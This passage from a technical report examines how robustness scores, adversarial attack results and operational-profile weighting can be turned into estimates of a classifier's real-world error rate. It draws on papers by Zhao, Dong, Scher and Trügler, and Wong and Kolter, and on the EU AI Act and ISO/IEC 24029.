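Even if a test has the right proportions, its inputs may not be independent, and conditions may change afterwards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats each use of a classifier as an independent draw from a stable operational profile. Consecutive frames from a car's camera are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames without an error cover only 100 seconds of driving, so the $3/n$ rule would give far too much confidence. Over a longer period, the weather, the roads and the software can change. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the estimated profile during operation and adding a detector for sudden changes.

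### Labels and proofs

The bound assumes that the correct label of $x$ is also correct for $x+\delta$. If a change turned a handwritten 4 into a 9, a model with proven robustness would still answer 4 and be wrong. For images, Zhao and colleagues rely on a property called $r$-separation, which means that any two inputs with different correct labels are at least $2r$ apart. A change smaller than $r$ therefore cannot turn an input into one from another class.

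*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) derives a limit $r$ from the closest pair of differently labelled pictures in a dataset. For CIFAR-10, $r=0.106$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is 27 brightness steps, more than three times the usual budget of 8. For MNIST, $r=0.369$, not far above the paper's cell size of 0.3. Collecting more pictures can lower these values but not raise them. Text has no agreed distance measure for stating such a limit.

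The proof must also show that the label is correct, not just that it stays constant. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input. No attack can change its answer, but it is wrong about every input that is not a dog.

If an engineer replaces certified accuracy with robust accuracy under an attack, the limit is no longer guaranteed. If robust accuracy is 70% under a weak attack and 45% under a better one, the calculated limit rises from 32% to 57%, and an even better attack might raise it again. Results also depend on how the attack is implemented. Cinà and colleagues score attacks by how close they come, over a range of budgets, to the best result of all the attacks tested on the same model. One version of the APGD attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in another public library scored 26%. They trace such differences to details like the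 number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

Random disturbances may well rarely cause the errors that a good attack misses. But this is a further assumption about the shape of the error set, and the engineer would have to support it with a noise test.

### From a wrong label to an accident

Only some wrong labels are dangerous. A car that mistakes a red light for green may cause a crash, but mistaking green for red only makes it stop. The engineer therefore needs a separate rate for each mistake and has to work out what the rest of the system does after it.

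Dong and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram that traces how component failures combine into an accident. An engineer can use it to calculate the accident rate from the component failure rates, or start from a tolerable accident rate and work out how reliable the classifier has to be.

A system's error rate also depends on whether its components fail together. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each miss 1% of obstacles, and the car hits an obstacle only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the car hits one obstacle in 10,000. But suppose instead that the sensors miss obstacles only in fog, which is present for 5% of obstacles, and that each sensor independently misses 20% of those. Each still misses 1% overall, but both miss $5\%\times20\%\times20\%=0.2\%$, or one in 500. Neither a classifier's average error rate nor its robust accuracy would reveal this 20-fold difference.

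### Attack failures as an upper limit

The bound makes the error rate under attack an upper limit on the error rate in use if no real change to a picture exceeds the budget, the attack never misses an error and the other assumptions hold. Under those conditions, dust, lens flare and sensor faults can't do more harm than the worst disturbance within the budget. If any condition fails, the error rate in use can be higher than the error rate under attack.

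A model's error rate under attack can be lower than its error rate on other inputs. In Taori and colleagues' survey, one adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified about 40% of images under PGD attacks with small budgets, but about 68% of corrupted images. Using the error rate under attack as an upper limit is especially risky for models trained to lower it.

Ordinary test error isn't a reliable lower limit on the real-world error rate either, since the recycling model errs less often at the plant that washes its bottles than on the test photographs.

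A tester might also divide the number of errors an attack finds by the attack's running time, which gives failures per second. Safety standards also state tolerable failure rates per unit of time, but the tester's figure is not comparable to them because it would double on a processor twice as fast, with no change to the deployed model.

### Perturbation models for one application

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, argue that no generic robustness score can stand in for a model of the disturbances in a particular application. They let the perturbation distribution depend on the input, since a temperature sensor may be noisier at high temperatures than at low ones, and a percentage cannot go above 100. Their measure, real-world robustness, is

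$$P_r(x)=1-\int \mathbf 1\big[f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big]\,p(\delta\mid x)\,d\delta .$$

Two inputs can be equally far from the nearest adversarial example and still differ in this measure. The boundary may curve around one input and away from the other, or the noise may be larger toward the boundary for one input than for the other. Suppose a model uses two sensor readings and changes its answer when the first rises by 1 unit, so that the nearest adversarial example is 1 unit away. If the first sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the second's 0.2, the answer changes 16% of the time. If the sensors swap noise levels, the distance stays the same, but the answer changes only about once in 3.5 million readings.

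Scher and Trügler show that the error rate also can't be inferred from how probable the nearest adversarial example is under the noise. Two such examples can be equally probable while a much larger region of other errors lies beyond one of them.

One study compared distance to the nearest adversarial example with real-world robustness on two small datasets, one of iris flowers and one of radar signals with 32 measurements each, drawing 10,000 noisy copies of each test input. The two measures ranked the inputs somewhat differently. Their correlation also varied with the strength of the noise, peaking at a strength that depends on the classifier. The strength of the noise in actual use depends on the application, so the two strengths would match only by chance.

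They instead propose plain random sampling from a perturbation model that experts write for the application. For continuous measurements, the model might be Gaussian noise with realistic correlations. For categories, it might be a table of how often a clerk enters one instead of another. The correlations made little difference for the radar data but changed the results for the iris data.

Scher and Trügler consider their method suitable only for inputs with few dimensions. That seems too pessimistic about the sampling, because the accuracy of a plain Monte Carlo estimate depends on the error rate and the number of draws, not the number of dimensions. Specifying a realistic distribution for 3,072 pixel values is harder. Their measure also counts any change of answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score. Replacing $f(x)$ with the correct label $y$ would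 turn the measure into a contribution to the error rate.

### Learning the perturbations from data

Nobody can write down fog or evening light as a simple formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead train a generator on pairs of pictures, one undisturbed and one disturbed. The generator $g$ takes a picture $x$ and a list of numbers $z$, and returns a disturbed version. The learned perturbation set is

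$$\mathcal S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

An attack then searches over $z$ instead of pixel changes, so a small budget can include a large but realistic change in the picture. Wong and Kolter want the set to contain close approximations of the real disturbed pictures. They also want a probabilistic version that makes such pictures likely, so that a user can sample disturbances from it.

For CIFAR-10, they trained the generator on the most severe level of 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage. They chose attack budgets from the generator's encodings of such pictures, and a budget of 10.2 covers 75% of the encodings. The other 25% of disturbances therefore exceed the budget, a figure that is usually missing for norm budgets. The last column of the table adds this 25% to the error rate under attack.

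| Training | Error rate on corrupted pictures | Error rate under attack, $\varepsilon=10.2$ | Sum with 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.0% | 89.9% | 114.9% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 28.8% | 76.4% | 101.4% |
| The corrupted pictures themselves | 12.3% | 82.2% | 107.2% |
| Random draws from the generator | 9.5% | 56.6% | 81.6% |
| Attacks through the generator | 9.7% | 44.4% | 69.4% |

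Even the lowest sum, 69.4%, is about seven times the measured error rate of 9.7%. With smaller budgets, the same model's sum rises to 83.9% at $\varepsilon=3.9$, which covers half of the encodings, and to over 100% at $\varepsilon=2.7$, which covers a quarter. None of these sums is a guaranteed limit, because the error rates come from attacks rather than proofs and the generator only approximates the corrupted pictures.

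The last two rows also show that a model can improve under realistic attacks without making fewer ordinary errors. Training with attacks instead of random draws lowered the error rate under attack by 12 points, but the error rate on corrupted pictures stayed about the same.

In a second experiment, Wong and Kolter trained networks to identify materials in photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting. Training on the photographs gave 45.2% accuracy across the lighting conditions and 27.1% under the strongest attack. Adversarial training through the generator raised accuracy under attack to 35.4% but lowered accuracy across the real lighting conditions to 41.7%. An engineer who expected ordinary changes in lighting and no attacker should therefore have chosen the model with lower accuracy under attack.

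### Dividing the input space into cells

An engineer who knows the operational profile can estimate the error rate directly instead of just bounding it. Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often use falls in each cell and how often the model errs there, multiply the two estimates for each cell, and add up the results. This is the weighted sum from the beginning of the report, with cells in place of kinds of input.

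1. Make the cells smaller than $r$, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Fit a smooth probability density to a sample of inputs from use, and read off each cell's share $w_i$. The sample needs no labels.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the model's errors to estimate $e_i$. For images, they use Webb and colleagues' multilevel splitting.
4. Add up the products and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

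If the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

$$\mathbb V[R]=\sum_i\Big(\bar e_i^{\,2}\,\mathbb V[w_i]+\bar w_i^{\,2}\,\mathbb V[e_i]+\mathbb V[w_i]\,\mathbb V[e_i]\Big),$$

where a bar marks the estimated value. In this invented example, the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Cell | Share of use | Error rate in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
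| A | 70% ± 2 | 1% ± 0.3 | 0.7% |
| B | 25% ± 2 | 8% ± 1 | 2.0% |
| C | 5% ± 1 | 40% ± 5 | 2.0% |

The estimated error rate is 4.7%. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so a 97.5% upper limit is $4.7+1.96\times0.6\approx5.9\%$. The unweighted average of the three cells is 16%. Cell C accounts for only 5% of use but 63% of the variance, so the engineer should next measure more precisely how often inputs from C occur.

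The independence assumption cannot be exactly right, because the shares must add up to 100%. When one is too high, others must be too low. Zhao and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify, but defend it as a first approximation.

When the engineer has only a short record of use, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends giving each share as a range and using those ranges to calculate a range for the final error rate. If the share of C is between 2% and 10%, and A makes up the difference, the error rate is between 3.5% and 6.7%, and a longer record would narrow that range.

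Zhao and colleagues tried their method on three artificial datasets with two input values each, and on two image datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Unweighted average of cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, main example | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
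| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

They trust the weighted estimate more than ordinary test error because it uses more tests. But if the test data represent real use, as the method assumes, ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the deployment error rate. For the sparse dataset, the weighted estimate is about a tenth of the ordinary test error. The stated upper limit is also 0.83%, because it accounts only for sampling error and not for mistaken assumptions.

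The method's treatment of cells with no labelled data is a likely cause. It takes the model's most common answer in such a cell as the correct one, so if the model is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no errors. For the images, the method probably overestimates the error rate, because it assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell. This amounts to adding strong independent noise to every pixel, and few real pictures are that noisy.

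The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of input values. For images, Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed the pictures to 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells, and tested only the most frequently used ones. Testing took 6.74 seconds per cell on CIFAR-10, or nearly two days for 23,000 cells. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, cautiously assuming that the model always errs in the rest adds one percentage point to the estimated error rate. Dong and colleagues instead test a random sample of regions, which gives rare regions a chance of being included but means that the sampling error must also be estimated.

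Proofs can replace sampling in this method. If the model is proved correct on 80% of a cell and inputs are spread evenly within it, the error rate in the cell is at most 20%. A successful attack is much less informative, since one error does not show how much of the cell the model gets wrong. But the weights can help direct an attack. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching for errors that are relatively likely to occur in use, because fixing errors that users almost never meet would do little for reliability.

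### When some inputs are attacks

If attackers alter a share $a$ of the inputs, the error rate is

$$R_a=(1-a)\,e+a\,s,$$

where $e$ is the error rate on ordinary inputs and $s$ the error rate on attacked ones. When the attacked inputs resemble the test set and the attackers are as capable as the test attack, $s$ is one minus robust accuracy. This is the one case in which an adversarial score enters the error rate directly.

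For the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues tested, ordinary training gave $e=5.1\%$ and $s=100\%$, and PGD training gave $e=16.2\%$ and $s=53.7\%$. The total error rates are as follows:

| Share of inputs attacked | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 6% | 17% |
| 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 30% | 34% | 27% |

PGD training lowers the total error rate only if attackers alter more than about 19% of the inputs. Records of real attacks are too incomplete to estimate this share, $a$, for most systems, though a company may be able to estimate it for its own.

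Both $a$ and $s$ depend on the attacker as well as the model. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds on 10% of them and can try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Attackers also choose inputs worth attacking, which may not resemble the test set, and they will probably attack more often once they succeed. If successful attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes, the engineer must also weight each term by the harm it represents.

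### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, resist faults and attacks, and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Developers must address adversarial examples, among other attacks, where appropriate. The article sets no numerical threshold for any of these properties and contains no rule for converting a robustness score into an error rate. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

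The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, for example to prove that a network's output stays stable over a stated range of inputs. Neither part prescribes a way to convert the results into a deployment error rate. A manufacturer that followed Part 2 might obtain the certified accuracy $c$ for the general bound, but would still have to measure how often real disturbances exceed $\varepsilon$.
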